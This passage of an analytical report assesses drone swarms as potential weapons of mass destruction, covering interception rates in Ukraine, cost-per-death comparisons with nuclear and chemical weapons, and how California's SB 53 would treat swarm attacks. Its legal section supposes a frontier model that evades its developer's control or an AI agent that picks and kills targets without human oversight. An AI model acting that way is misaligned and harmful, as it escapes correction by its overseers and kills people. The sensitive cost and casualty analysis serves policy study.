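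Scharre told Breaking Defense that as the threat grows, people have more reason to invest in countermeasures. The record in Ukraine supports that, but also shows that catching up takes months. By the count in h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), Russia launched roughly 1,960 drones in the last full week of November. Jet drones were a little under three fifths of those launched but nearly four fifths of those that got through. An army losing ground to a new weapon can adapt before the next month's attacks, but adapting afterwards would not help a city that is hit only once, by surprise.

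When defences already stop most drones, small changes in the interception rate also make a large difference. Against 10,000 drones, raising the rate from 80% to 95% cuts the number that get through from 2,000 to 500. Cutting the attacker's arsenal by three quarters would have the same effect.

It's doubtful whether such rates would hold against ten thousand drones at once. Russia launched an average of about 273 a day in that November week, and the largest single-day attacks have involved about a thousand. Ukraine's defences are already short of ammunition. F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of the jet drones that Ukraine stops, according to Fenbert, and Drapatyi admitted to problems with their missile supply.

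The rates are also for Shaheds, so they are a poor guide to an attack with small drones. Shaheds are large and fly for hours over defended territory, so radar operators have time to see them and people have time to reach shelter. Small drones launched a short distance from their victims would give far less warning. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) also reports that Ukraine neutralised more than 43,000 smaller, battlefield drones that month, but that figure can't be converted to a rate without the number launched.

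### Bases and cities

Almost all the defences in the catalogue suit a military base better than a city. A base has guards, a perimeter and few bystanders, and its commander can open fire. Weaver pointed out that police can't fire bullets or lasers over a crowded street, that a city would find a million-dollar system outrageously expensive, and that an army won't leave secret equipment in patrol cars. He wanted defences whose stray shots would only annoy or injure people, and in 2017 he saw no research programme to develop them.

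The United States still looked poorly prepared eight years later. Unmanned Airspace's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation* describes a three-hour exercise in October 2025 in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where officials from several agencies worked through an imaginary attack by a swarm of small drones. The organisers concluded that a coordinated attack could overwhelm local, state and federal responders, and found gaps in both legal powers and equipment. Congress partly fixed the legal problem that December by letting trained state and local police stop threatening drones, but buying the equipment and training the officers takes much longer.

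Kallenborn expects swarms to be most effective against infantry and massed civilians because they are poorly defended. Civilians have "little to no protection", and foot soldiers seldom carry much that can shoot down aircraft. Soldiers spread out, but a swarm can do the same. Military bases are vulnerable too, as the June 2025 attack on Russia's bombers showed, but a base commander who expects drones can take measures against them, while the organisers of a market or festival usually can't.

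Swarms are easier to defend against, though, than the other weapons on Kallenborn's list. Only a deep shelter and enough warning help against a nuclear blast. Gas masks work against some chemical agents, but others act through the skin, and few civilians own protective suits. A wall or a closed door gives at least some protection against a small drone. In his assessment, many defences against swarms exist, but the people most at risk have hardly any of them.

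Scharre was right that effective defences exist, but whether they would be in place when an attack came depends on budgets, laws and advance warning, as his remark about institutions implies.

### Governments as buyers and users

Scharre's first assumption is that governments mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. No government has done that in public. The major powers could surely afford to, and Russell counted more than a dozen countries working on highly capable autonomous weapons in 2022. But the major powers have little reason to want a weapon that mainly kills unprotected civilians, and several already have nuclear weapons.

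Russell's favourite precedent is the American decision to give up biological weapons. In 1966, a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap weapons of mass extermination. His successor, Richard Nixon, came to believe that such weapons would eventually reduce American security, and gave them up in 1969. Russell uses this precedent to argue that the great powers should accept a ban on small autonomous weapons out of self-interest. If he is right about their interests, those powers are also unlikely to build such weapons to carry out massacres.

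But his argument doesn't depend on their doing so. Armies buy small attack drones by the million for use against soldiers and vehicles, and they are gradually adding autonomy. A weapon designed for the front could later be used to kill civilians, whatever its makers intended. The worry behind the assumption is less far-fetched than Scharre's wording suggests.

Weaker states are a more plausible danger, as Aguirre and his sceptical reader agreed. They can buy armed drones they can't develop themselves, since Turkey and China already export them to countries at war. Some lack other means of killing at a distance. A government that used such weapons against a minority within its own borders would face almost no air defences, so the interception rates from Ukraine would not apply.

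Russell and others looked for a compromise that would ban only the smallest autonomous weapons. At a meeting in Tegmark's house in Boston in 2019, supporters and opponents of a ban discussed a minimum size for the weapons and their explosive charges. The idea was modelled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding bullets but not artillery. It would have let major powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines. Russell thought this better than nothing, but expected manufacturers to push against the limit and a black market to emerge.

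### Proxies

Scharre thought governments could probably keep military weapons away from terrorists. Governments more often hand such weapons over than fail to secure them. Aguirre gave the example of weapons that passed from Syria to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia. A government that arms a group can also deny responsibility for its attacks. The Houthis, whom Iran supports, claimed the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, but Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, so it was unclear whom to punish.

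Iran's alleged networks also show that the motive exists. In November 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with helping to organise nearly 20 attacks on Jewish communities and a planned bombing of RAF Fairford, an English air base that American bombers were using. In September, British police had stopped three suspicious vans on the way to the base. One of the accused men passed coded messages from a Brooklyn jail through phone calls to his mother and sister, according to *US charges 3 men with plotting terror attacks* (Sisak, Neumeister and Tucker, 2026). Iran denies involvement.

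That alleged bomb plot is evidence of intent, but not of an ability to launch drones in large numbers. A sponsor that supplied thousands of autonomous drones would also run a greater risk than one that supplied explosives, because few countries could have made the drones and their wreckage would be all over the city. Proxies are still the most likely exception to the third assumption, because they can combine a state's factories with a small group's willingness to kill civilians.

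### Small groups

A group without a sponsor would find a mass attack much harder. In *A Plague of Locusts?*, Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2023) examined whether terrorists might use several drones at once, either coordinated with one another or just launched together. They drew on research about suicide bombing, air power, terrorist innovation and the use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to assess what terrorists might want and what they could manage. In a shorter article, *Swarming Terror* (2022), they say that terrorists could get many drones quite easily but would face considerable challenges in using them. They still include mass casualties at the high end of possible outcomes.

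Real attacks have stayed small. Kallenborn reports that the Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, but these were separate attacks. The largest well-documented attacks by groups other than national armies have grown slowly. An attack in Syria in 2018 used 13 drones, and the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities used ten to 18. In January 2024, American and British forces shot down 18 drones and three missiles that the Houthis had fired towards ships in the Red Sea. That April, Myanmar's resistance said it had sent 29 drones to attack military sites in the capital. The junta reported no casualties.

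All of these groups were fighting wars and held territory, which gave them room to build and test weapons. Terrorists in countries at peace have done less. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) finds that lone attackers and small cells, including supporters of the Islamic State and right-wing extremists, increasingly try to use commercial drones to watch targets, carry weapons or attack.

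Two cases from 2025 fit that description. In May, the FBI arrested a former National Guardsman in Michigan over a plan to shoot people on behalf of the Islamic State at an army site. Prosecutors said he had scouted the site with a drone. In October, Belgian police arrested three young people in Antwerp over a suspected jihadist plot against politicians, reportedly including the prime minister, Bart De Wever. Prosecutors saw signs that the suspects meant to attach a load to a drone. Neither case involved anything like a swarm, and the arrests came before anyone was hurt.

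Dass adds that commercial drones can't carry much but can cause panic out of proportion to the damage. If panic is the aim, one drone may be enough, and a group has less reason to take on the expense and risk of acquiring thousands. Each extra supplier, helper and storeroom also gives the police another chance to discover the plot.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* warns that terrorists are learning from the war in Ukraine. Cheap drones now let them strike accurately from a distance, which only armies could do before. This makes more and deadlier attacks likely, but it does much less to help a small cell assemble an arsenal.

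A forecast Scharre made in 2018 has held up well. He expected non-state groups to launch more and larger multi-drone attacks, with greater autonomy and eventually with cooperating drones, but not on a scale that would make it reasonable to talk of weapons of mass destruction. The attacks have become more frequent, but the largest have only about doubled in size, and there is no clearly documented case of a non-state group using a cooperating swarm.

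The forecast missed that armed groups other than national armies would become deadlier by obtaining larger drones, which they can use one at a time. For example, rescuers blamed Sudan's Rapid Support Forces for the mosque strike in El Fasher, which probably took a single drone.

### Bogosian's objection

Kyle Bogosian, the sceptical reader who debated Aguirre in 2020, knew of nobody who was publicly developing such drones, even though three years had passed since the film and its makers kept saying that the technology was cheap and nearly ready. He thought this suggested that the drones were "not so easy or useful".

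He also gave reasons why a mass attack might fall short of its planners' aims. Small drones can't fly far or for long. Most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and once an attack began, warnings would spread by phone within minutes. Producing hundreds of thousands of autonomous weapons would take a serious industrial effort, which he thought beyond any group without a state. He found it equally unrealistic that an army would build drones for mass murder and then lose them to terrorists.

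Aguirre replied that the film was meant as speculation, and that nuclear war is a real risk even though it hasn't happened. The comparison misses Bogosian's point, because several countries have built the weapons for a large-scale nuclear war, and he was asking why nobody seemed to be building these. Aguirre's better reply was that companies were already developing something close, such as the Kargu, a dinner-plate-sized Turkish drone that a UN panel later reported from Libya.

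Later events have contradicted part of Bogosian's claim. When Russell presented the film in Geneva in 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily told him that such weapons couldn't exist for another 25 or 30 years. Within a decade, Russia had probably fielded one, the V2U. Small drones that kill individual people have also proved very useful in war.

But the weapon in the film, a tiny drone that hunts people by itself and comes in enormous numbers, has still not been seen publicly nine years later. Its absence could reflect difficulty or lack of demand. Choussat's reasoning about the battlefield suggests that lack of demand explains much of it, since armies at war need weapons that can tell a tank from a decoy and a friend from an enemy. That supports the claim that such drones are "not useful", at least to the customers who pay for most weapons development. It is weaker evidence that they are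 "not easy" to build, because hardly anyone with the necessary money appears to have tried.

This makes the absence less reassuring than it looks, because demand can change faster than engineering, for instance if a government decides to empty a region of its people. Bogosian's practical points have held up better. Warnings and shelter do seem to keep deaths low in Ukrainian cities, and non-state groups have come nowhere near the numbers he thought they couldn't reach. Aguirre objected that this kind of analysis allows for improvements in defence but not in attack, and that protecting every public place would itself be a heavy burden. Both objections are fair, but they concern the future and don't show that a mass attack would be easy now.

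### Why swarms would deter badly

States also keep weapons of mass destruction to deter attacks by other states. If swarms were a good deterrent, many governments would have a motive to stockpile them, and Scharre's first assumption would look more plausible. Kallenborn thinks swarms would be a poor deterrent, because a threat works only if the enemy believes the weapons will get through.

The air war over Ukraine supports his view. Ukraine now stops at least 80% of even Russia's fastest drones. From September to November 2026 it stopped only 8% of ballistic missiles, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). A state that wanted to be certain of retaliating would therefore choose ballistic missiles over drones.

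Swarms do have some advantages over chemical and biological weapons. Kallenborn notes that those weapons rarely achieve their theoretical death tolls, because they depend so much on wind, temperature and humidity, and that symptoms of a biological attack may take days to appear. Drones would act at once and depend less on the weather.

An attacker can also send any number of drones. Kallenborn thinks this would help a state control a crisis, because it could send a few as a signal or many as an attack. Russell fears this could let a conflict escalate gradually from ten casualties to a hundred thousand without anyone crossing an obvious line. Russell's worry seems more serious for deterrence, because part of what restrains nuclear-armed states is that everyone knows when someone has used a nuclear weapon.

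Aguirre expects autonomous weapons to be hard to trace, which would help in a surprise attack, but a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it. A government that displayed its swarm to frighten a neighbour would also give the neighbour a reason to buy defences. The threat would work best against countries too poor to buy them, and Choussat's prediction that cheap drones will tempt some states to use them as a deterrent is most believable in those cases.

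## How a swarm's possible death toll compares with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

The earlier formula for deaths (drones launched × share that arrive × deaths per arrival) also gives the cost of each death:

cost per death = (price of one drone × delivery factor) ÷ (share that arrive × deaths per arrival)

The delivery factor accounts for the cost of getting the drones to their targets. A factor of two means delivery costs as much as the drones.

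### Aguirre's estimate

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020), Anthony Aguirre estimated the cost of a drone swarm attack. He thought mass production with near-future technology could plausibly bring the price down to $100 per drone. He assumed that delivery would double the cost, that half the drones would succeed, and that each success would kill one person. That gives $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5, or $400 per death. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and $40 million.

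He cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people and injure 400,000. On his assumptions, killing 200,000 people with drones would take 400,000 drones and cost $80 million. He puts the cost of a nuclear warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development. He concludes that the drones would be just as cost-effective to make and use, and far cheaper to develop.

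Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) give more specific prices in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. An American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million, and a Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million. A North Korean warhead costs an estimated $18 million to $53 million. If one such warhead killed 200,000 people, each death would cost between $90 and $265, which is less than Aguirre's $400. Maas et al. judge that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing WMD, "although not dramatically so".

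The price per warhead understates the cost of nuclear weapons for a state that has none, because such a state must first pay for a nuclear programme. For that state, a swarm could cost many times Aguirre's figure and still be cheaper. The swarm would also have development costs, which Aguirre expects to be relatively minor for a major military but doesn't estimate.

### Less favourable numbers

Nobody is known to sell an autonomous attack drone for $100. Choussat's price for a small piloted one is $500, and drones that can search a building on their own cost tens of thousands of dollars.

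A 50% success rate also looks high against a prepared defender. *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports a RUSI finding that Ukraine must send 100 to 150 long-range drones for ten to get through. According to Petriv's *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn*, the share of Russian drones reaching their targets rose from 5% in early 2025 to about 15% that spring. These large drones cross a lot of defended territory, so small ones launched near an unprepared city might do much better.

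If a drone costs $500, delivery doubles that cost, and one drone in ten arrives and kills one person, each death costs $10,000. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would take a million drones and $1 billion.

That still assumes one death per drone that gets through. In the mass bombardments of Ukraine, about nine in ten of the drones that got through killed nobody, but many of those were aimed at infrastructure. Ukraine's count of its own hits is closer to small drones hunting people. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Army of Drones bonus program delivers results* reports 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025, with nearly 240,000 soldiers killed or critically wounded, or about 0.29 per hit. The ministry's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) reports about 193,500 killed or seriously wounded in roughly the first half of 2026, or a little under 0.2 per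 hit.

These ratios understate how badly drones harm the people they hit, because most of the hits were on vehicles, other drones and other equipment. The ratios also overstate deaths, because the ministry counts the dead and the badly wounded together.

The 2025 figure allows a rough check on the whole calculation. Ukraine made close to three million small piloted drones that year, according to the Institute for the Study of War, so it killed or critically wounded about one soldier for every 12 or 13 drones made. At $500 per drone, doubled for delivery, that is about $12,500 per soldier, and more per death. The $10,000 figure is therefore not especially high for a war against soldiers, though it may be for an attack on civilians caught in the open.

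The table changes Aguirre's inputs one or more at a time. The delivery factor is two throughout. These are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Case | Price | Share arriving | Deaths per arrival | Cost per death | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's estimate | $100 | 1 in 2 | 1 | $400 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| Higher price | $500 | 1 in 2 | 1 | $2,000 | 200,000 | $200 million |
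| Fewer arrive | $100 | 1 in 10 | 1 | $2,000 | 1 million | $200 million |
| Higher price, fewer arrive | $500 | 1 in 10 | 1 | $10,000 | 1 million | $1 billion |
| The same, but most arrivals kill nobody | $500 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | $100,000 | 10 million | $10 billion |
| Price of a drone that can search a building | $20,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 | $80,000 | 200,000 | $8 billion |

The toll is equally sensitive to proportional changes in each input. As the second and third rows show, a fivefold rise in price reduces it as much as a fivefold fall in the share of drones arriving. But the price is the most uncertain input, varying by a factor of 200 across the table, while deaths per arrival vary by ten and the share arriving by five. The price therefore matters most for an attacker with a fixed budget, and it depends mainly on how cheap autonomy becomes. For a state that already has a million drones, the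 price no longer matters, and the toll depends on how many get through and how many people each one kills.

The table also holds these inputs constant, which is least realistic for the largest attacks. San Francisco has a little over 800,000 residents, so 100,000 deaths would be about one in eight, and many people would have taken shelter long before the toll got that high.

### What other weapons have done

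Past uses of WMD have killed from a handful of people to more than a hundred thousand. The next table shows how many drones would cause as many deaths at three rates. Aguirre assumes one death for every two drones. One death per ten drones is the less favourable case above, and one per hundred is roughly the rate in the mass bombardments in Ukraine.

| Event | Deaths | Drones at 1 death per 2 | At 1 per 10 | At 1 per 100 |
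|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 14 | 28 | 140 | 1,400 |
| Halabja, 1988 | 3,200 to 5,000 | 6,400 to 10,000 | 32,000 to 50,000 | 320,000 to 500,000 |
| Nagasaki, 1945 | 39,000 to 80,000 | 78,000 to 160,000 | 390,000 to 800,000 | 3.9 to 8 million |
| Gas in the First World War | About 90,000 | 180,000 | 900,000 | 9 million |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 90,000 to 146,000 | 180,000 to 292,000 | 900,000 to 1.5 million | 9 to 15 million |

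The figures for the two atomic bombs and the First World War come from Kallenborn. His Hiroshima range includes about 20,000 soldiers.

Drones have already killed more people than the best-known chemical attack by terrorists, without swarms or autonomy. In that attack, the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on underground trains in Tokyo, which injured thousands but killed only 14, including one victim who died 25 years later. The drone strikes on a kindergarten and hospital in Kalogi killed 114.

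In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed at least 3,200 people. A swarm would need tens of thousands of drones to kill as many, if it took ten drones to kill one person. A state could easily buy that many piloted drones, but no one has shown that it could make them all find people by themselves.

Gas seems to have killed about as many people in the First World War as the atomic bomb did in Hiroshima, but armies took more than three years and used over 100,000 tonnes of chemicals to do it. Gas is classed as a weapon of mass destruction even though only about one in fourteen of its casualties died. A swarm might well kill a larger share of its casualties.

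Maas and colleagues quote Kallenborn's view that swarms could cause "the same level of destruction, death, and injury" as the atomic bombs of 1945. At one death per ten drones, matching the death toll would take about a million drones, all used against the same city, whereas Hiroshima took one aircraft with one bomb. The claim about destruction seems wrong unless the drones carried large bombs, because small charges that kill individuals leave buildings standing. Hiroshima is also a low standard for comparison with nuclear weapons, since some later bombs were thousands of times more powerful.

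Biological weapons are the hardest to compare because they have killed far fewer people than they could. Kallenborn recalls that William Cohen, a former US defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar to represent the amount of anthrax that could kill half of Washington if dispersed properly. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Japan's germ attacks on China during the Second World War killed far more, but estimates differ enormously.

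A contagious disease doesn't fit the formula, because it can go on killing without any further attack. Biological weapons may also be by far the cheapest. A 1969 UN study cited by Maas and colleagues put the cost of causing civilian casualties over a square kilometre at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons. These figures are too old and measure something too different to compare directly with Aguirre's $400, but the gap is several hundredfold, so biological weapons would probably still be cheaper even if the estimates were far off.

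An attack that killed 3,000 people would be roughly on the scale of Halabja and far deadlier than any chemical attack by terrorists, but its death toll would be about a thirtieth of the lowest estimate for Hiroshima. Saying that swarms can kill "like a WMD" therefore means little without a specific weapon for comparison.

### A million deaths

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk use higher thresholds, but they disagree on the number. In an early and influential definition, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that 10,000 deaths might not count as a global catastrophe, while ten million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would. Maas and colleagues set their threshold between those death tolls. They require at least one million deaths across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. By this definition, a swarm that killed a million people in a single country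 would not be a global catastrophe.

They doubt that autonomous weapons will reach this level soon. One reason is cost, since states that want to kill on that scale already have other weapons. The other is the difficulty of producing enough drones. They cite a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Janes that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. They also expected annual consumer purchases to rise from about five million drones in 2020 to 9.6 million by 2030. Insect-sized drones might be easier to make by the billion, but could probably do little more than reconnaissance.

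They also list reasons they might be wrong. States could increase production if they expected to fight an equally strong opponent, and the US Navy was already discussing attacks by "super swarms" of up to a million drones in 2020. Prices could also fall, and if commercial factories all switched to making autonomous weapons, attacks on the scale of a global catastrophe could become feasible.

Production has since grown far beyond those forecasts. Russia made about two million small piloted drones in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) puts Ukraine's 2026 production of these drones at eight to nine million. President Zelensky said Ukraine was making ten million drones of all types a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026).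 Deliveries to Ukraine's army by October 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025 (Powers, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026).

One country at war therefore makes about as many drones in a year as Maas and colleagues expected consumers worldwide to buy in 2030. The 2,000 attack drones in the Janes forecast equal about two hours of Ukrainian output, though Janes presumably meant much larger aircraft. Large drones are still much scarcer. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's drone order for 2026 at just over 100,000 (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*).

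A million deaths would take ten million drones at one death per ten drones, or a hundred million at one per hundred. Ukraine produces about ten million drones a year, so the number required is no longer a strong reason to think a catastrophe on this scale is out of reach.

Production is now a smaller obstacle than others that remain. Nearly all of these drones need pilots and fly only short distances, so millions of them would have to be brought close to people in several parts of the world. The war also suggests that deaths accumulate slowly even when enormous numbers of drones are used. By Ukraine's own count, its drones killed or seriously wounded about 193,500 Russian soldiers in roughly the first half of 2026. At that pace, they would take more than two and a half years to cause a million such casualties, and many of those soldiers would survive. Maas and colleagues' conclusion still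 looks right for the near term, although half of their argument for it is out of date.

### Turchin's estimate for all of humanity

Alexey Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* considers human extinction, a far higher threshold than a million deaths. The simplest model assumes ten billion people, one $30 drone per person (the price of a cheap camera drone in 2018), and no failures. The drones would cost $300 billion, before any spending on delivery. Based on the largest military projects, Turchin estimates that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, and concludes that the drones of the time posed no danger of extinction.

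If every drone succeeded, a price of $10 each would fit the $100 billion budget. One of Turchin's conditions is a price below $1, which makes sense if most drones fail. At $1 each, an attacker could lose nine in ten drones and stay within the budget, not counting delivery.

He sets three other conditions for autonomous weapons to become a global catastrophic risk. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would have to arrive late compared with narrower AI and better manufacturing. Defences would have to lag behind attack, and the world's armed forces would have to treat swarms that can kill civilians as a strategic weapon. Even then, he thinks swarms alone are unlikely to cause human extinction, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

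Most of these conditions look no closer in 2026. General-purpose AI has advanced quickly, the cheapest attack drones still cost hundreds of dollars, and no government has publicly adopted such a strategy. The condition on defence is harder to judge, because Ukraine stops most of the drones sent against it but most cities are far less well defended. Turchin also thought advances in manufacturing could allow tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. Ukraine's ten million a year is about a thousandth of ten billion, the low end of that range.

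### Escalation to nuclear war

Autonomous weapons could also contribute to a global catastrophe by making nuclear war more likely, even if they killed few people themselves. Maas and colleagues think combining military AI with nuclear weapons has a significantly higher potential for global catastrophe than autonomous weapons alone.

Aguirre expects armies to make their autonomous weapons unpredictable, so that an enemy's machines can't exploit them. When two such forces meet, they might react to each other too fast for anyone to intervene, and a clash that neither government wanted could grow into a war.

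He then estimates the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades at between 0.5% and 20%, and the deaths in its first year at one to seven billion. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its present value, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and about 150 million. The lower figure is five times the 100,000 deaths in his swarm calculation.

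The weak point is the tenth, which he assumes for the sake of the calculation. There is no evidence of how much autonomous weapons raise the risk of nuclear war, or whether they raise it at all. The closest real test was in June 2025, when Ukraine used remotely piloted drones to attack Russian bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. That is mildly reassuring about one deliberate attack by a known enemy, but it is much weaker evidence about an accidental clash between machines, when neither side is sure who began it.

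## Whether a swarm attack would meet the California and New York definitions

Under AI laws in California and New York, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, whereas researchers who study global catastrophes set their thresholds at a million deaths or more. California passed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

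Several drone attacks in Syria and Sudan have each killed more than 50 people, so a swarm attack could plausibly kill that many too. But both laws count such deaths only if a very large general-purpose AI model behaved in one of three listed ways. Most swarm attacks would involve no such model, or a model doing something that isn't on the list.

### The parts of the definition

The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws. Its definition of a catastrophic risk has six parts, and all of them must hold:

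1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
3. That activity would materially contribute to the harm.
4. The harm is large enough: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or damage to property and loss of it come to over $1 billion.
5. The harm arises from a single incident.
6. In that incident, a frontier model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits one of a few crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

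The law defines a risk rather than an event, so an attack would not by itself meet the definition. The developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen it, but that would be a hard case to make for drone swarms because Stuart Russell and others have publicly warned about them for years.

A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A foundation model is trained on a broad set of data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. The models behind the leading chatbots are examples. Software that only recognises people or vehicles is not a foundation model.

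SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute". The phrase presumably means playing more than a trivial part in the harm, but not necessarily causing it alone. The word "storage" extends the definition to theft, because a developer may create a risk by guarding its model badly, even without releasing it.

### More than 50 people in a single incident

Deaths and serious injuries probably count together, so 20 people killed and 31 seriously injured would be enough to meet the threshold. Russia's bombardment of 14 October 2026, which killed at least 17 people and injured 67, would meet it if at least 34 of the injuries were serious. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury".

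At the rates used earlier for comparing weapons, killing 51 people would take about 100 to 5,000 drones. No group other than a national army has launched even 100 in a well-documented attack, but a few large drones bombing a crowd can pass the threshold.

An attack by hundreds of drones on one stadium is plainly a single incident. The 111 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine in July 2026 wouldn't be counted together, because they died over a long campaign. Simultaneous attacks by one group on three cities are harder to classify, because SB 53 has no test for where one incident ends and another begins. Insurers disputed a similar question after September 11, when the leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed for two occurrences because two airliners had hit two towers. Juries gave different answers for different policies.

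Under the damage threshold, property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in a company's share value doesn't count. Lawyers could still argue about whether to value a damaged aircraft at the cost of repair or replacement, and whether an oil plant that stops pumping for a week has lost property or only postponed sales.

### What the model must do

The first kind of conduct on the list is "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a CBRN weapon. Help with drones that carry explosives doesn't qualify, no matter how many people they could kill.

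SB 53 lists the four CBRN weapon types instead of using the broader term "weapon of mass destruction" from the state's criminal law. That law, as reproduced by the legal website FindLaw, defines the term to include an aircraft "used as a destructive weapon". If a drone counts as an aircraft, a single armed drone could be a WMD in a California criminal trial, as it could under the federal criminal code.

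The second kind is conduct by the model itself, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The clause doesn't require the overseer to have good intentions. A terrorist who approves every strike is supervising the model, so the attack would fall outside this clause. SB 53 regulates AI developers, and other laws already punish the terrorist, so this result is less perverse than it seems.

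The third is evading the control of the developer or the user. A model that copied itself out of its developer's computers against instructions would be a clear case. Theft is different because a stolen model hasn't evaded anyone. Tricking a chatbot into ignoring its developer's rules is somewhere in between, because the developer has lost some control but the model is still doing what its user wants.

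In the opening findings of SB 53, the legislature gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risks. These examples match the list fairly closely and do not include conventional weapons.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. A risk doesn't count if it comes from:

- information in a model's output that anyone could find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model;
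- lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

### Six attacks

The table applies the definition to six imaginary attacks. Each is a single incident, and the drones carry explosives except in the last case.

| Attack | Large enough? | What decides it | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
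| A group uses a chatbot to write control software and kills 60 people | Yes | Listed conduct: people direct the attack | Probably not |
| An AI agent built on a frontier model directs the drones and kills 60 people | Yes | Whether anyone meaningfully oversees the agent | Probably yes |
| A small vision model on each drone picks the targets, and 60 people die | Yes | No frontier model is involved | No |
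| The US military uses a frontier model lawfully in an attack that kills 60 people | Yes | Exclusion for lawful federal activity | No |
| Drones destroy $2 billion worth of aircraft | Yes | Listed conduct: destroying property is not on the list | Probably not |
| A group uses a model's help to spread a chemical agent by drone | If more than 50 people die or are seriously hurt | Whether the help was expert-level and concerned the weapon's creation or release | Probably yes |

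In the chatbot case, a person asks a model for software, the model writes it, and people use it to commit murder. The software isn't a CBRN weapon, and the model hasn't escaped anyone's control. To bring the case under the law, a lawyer would have to argue that the model itself committed a crime without supervision.

The best version of that argument starts from California's rule that anyone who aids and abets a murder is guilty of murder. A human programmer who knowingly wrote the code for the killers could be convicted. But a chatbot might have had no sign that the software was for an attack. The original RAISE Act and SB 1047, an earlier California bill, both explicitly mentioned aiding and abetting. SB 53 doesn't, which suggests that the omission was deliberate. The person who requested and used the code also supervised the model to some degree.

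The developer could invoke the exclusion for public information if similar software was already available from a source other than a foundation model. A rival company's chatbot wouldn't qualify as such a source.

**The agent.** An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using other software. If the attackers gave it a goal and it then selected the victims and ordered each strike, a human who did the same would be committing murder, so the remaining dispute would be about whether there was meaningful human oversight. The developer's lawyers might point out that the attackers launched the drones and could have called them back. If that's all the attackers did, their oversight hardly seems "meaningful", since they never saw a target before a drone struck it. The case would be much closer if a person had a few seconds to approve each target.

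The developer could also argue that murder requires malice and a computer program has none. This seems weak, because the clause treats the conduct as if a human had committed it. If the agent attacked people against its users' wishes, the definition would be easier to meet, because it also lists evading a user's control, whether or not the result is a crime.

A vision model that recognises people in camera images is too narrow to be a foundation model, and training it takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. An attack by drones using such a model would therefore fall outside the definition however many people it killed, even though the drones would kill without human oversight, as the crime clause describes. These drones are essentially the weapon in *Slaughterbots*, and Kallenborn classes a swarm of them as a weapon of mass destruction.

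Lawyers might argue about where the small model came from, because SB 53 counts the computing power used to modify a model as well as the power used to train it originally. If engineers compressed a frontier model until it fitted on a drone, the result might still legally be a frontier model. If they instead trained a new, small model on the frontier model's output, a technique called knowledge distillation, the new model probably wouldn't be one.

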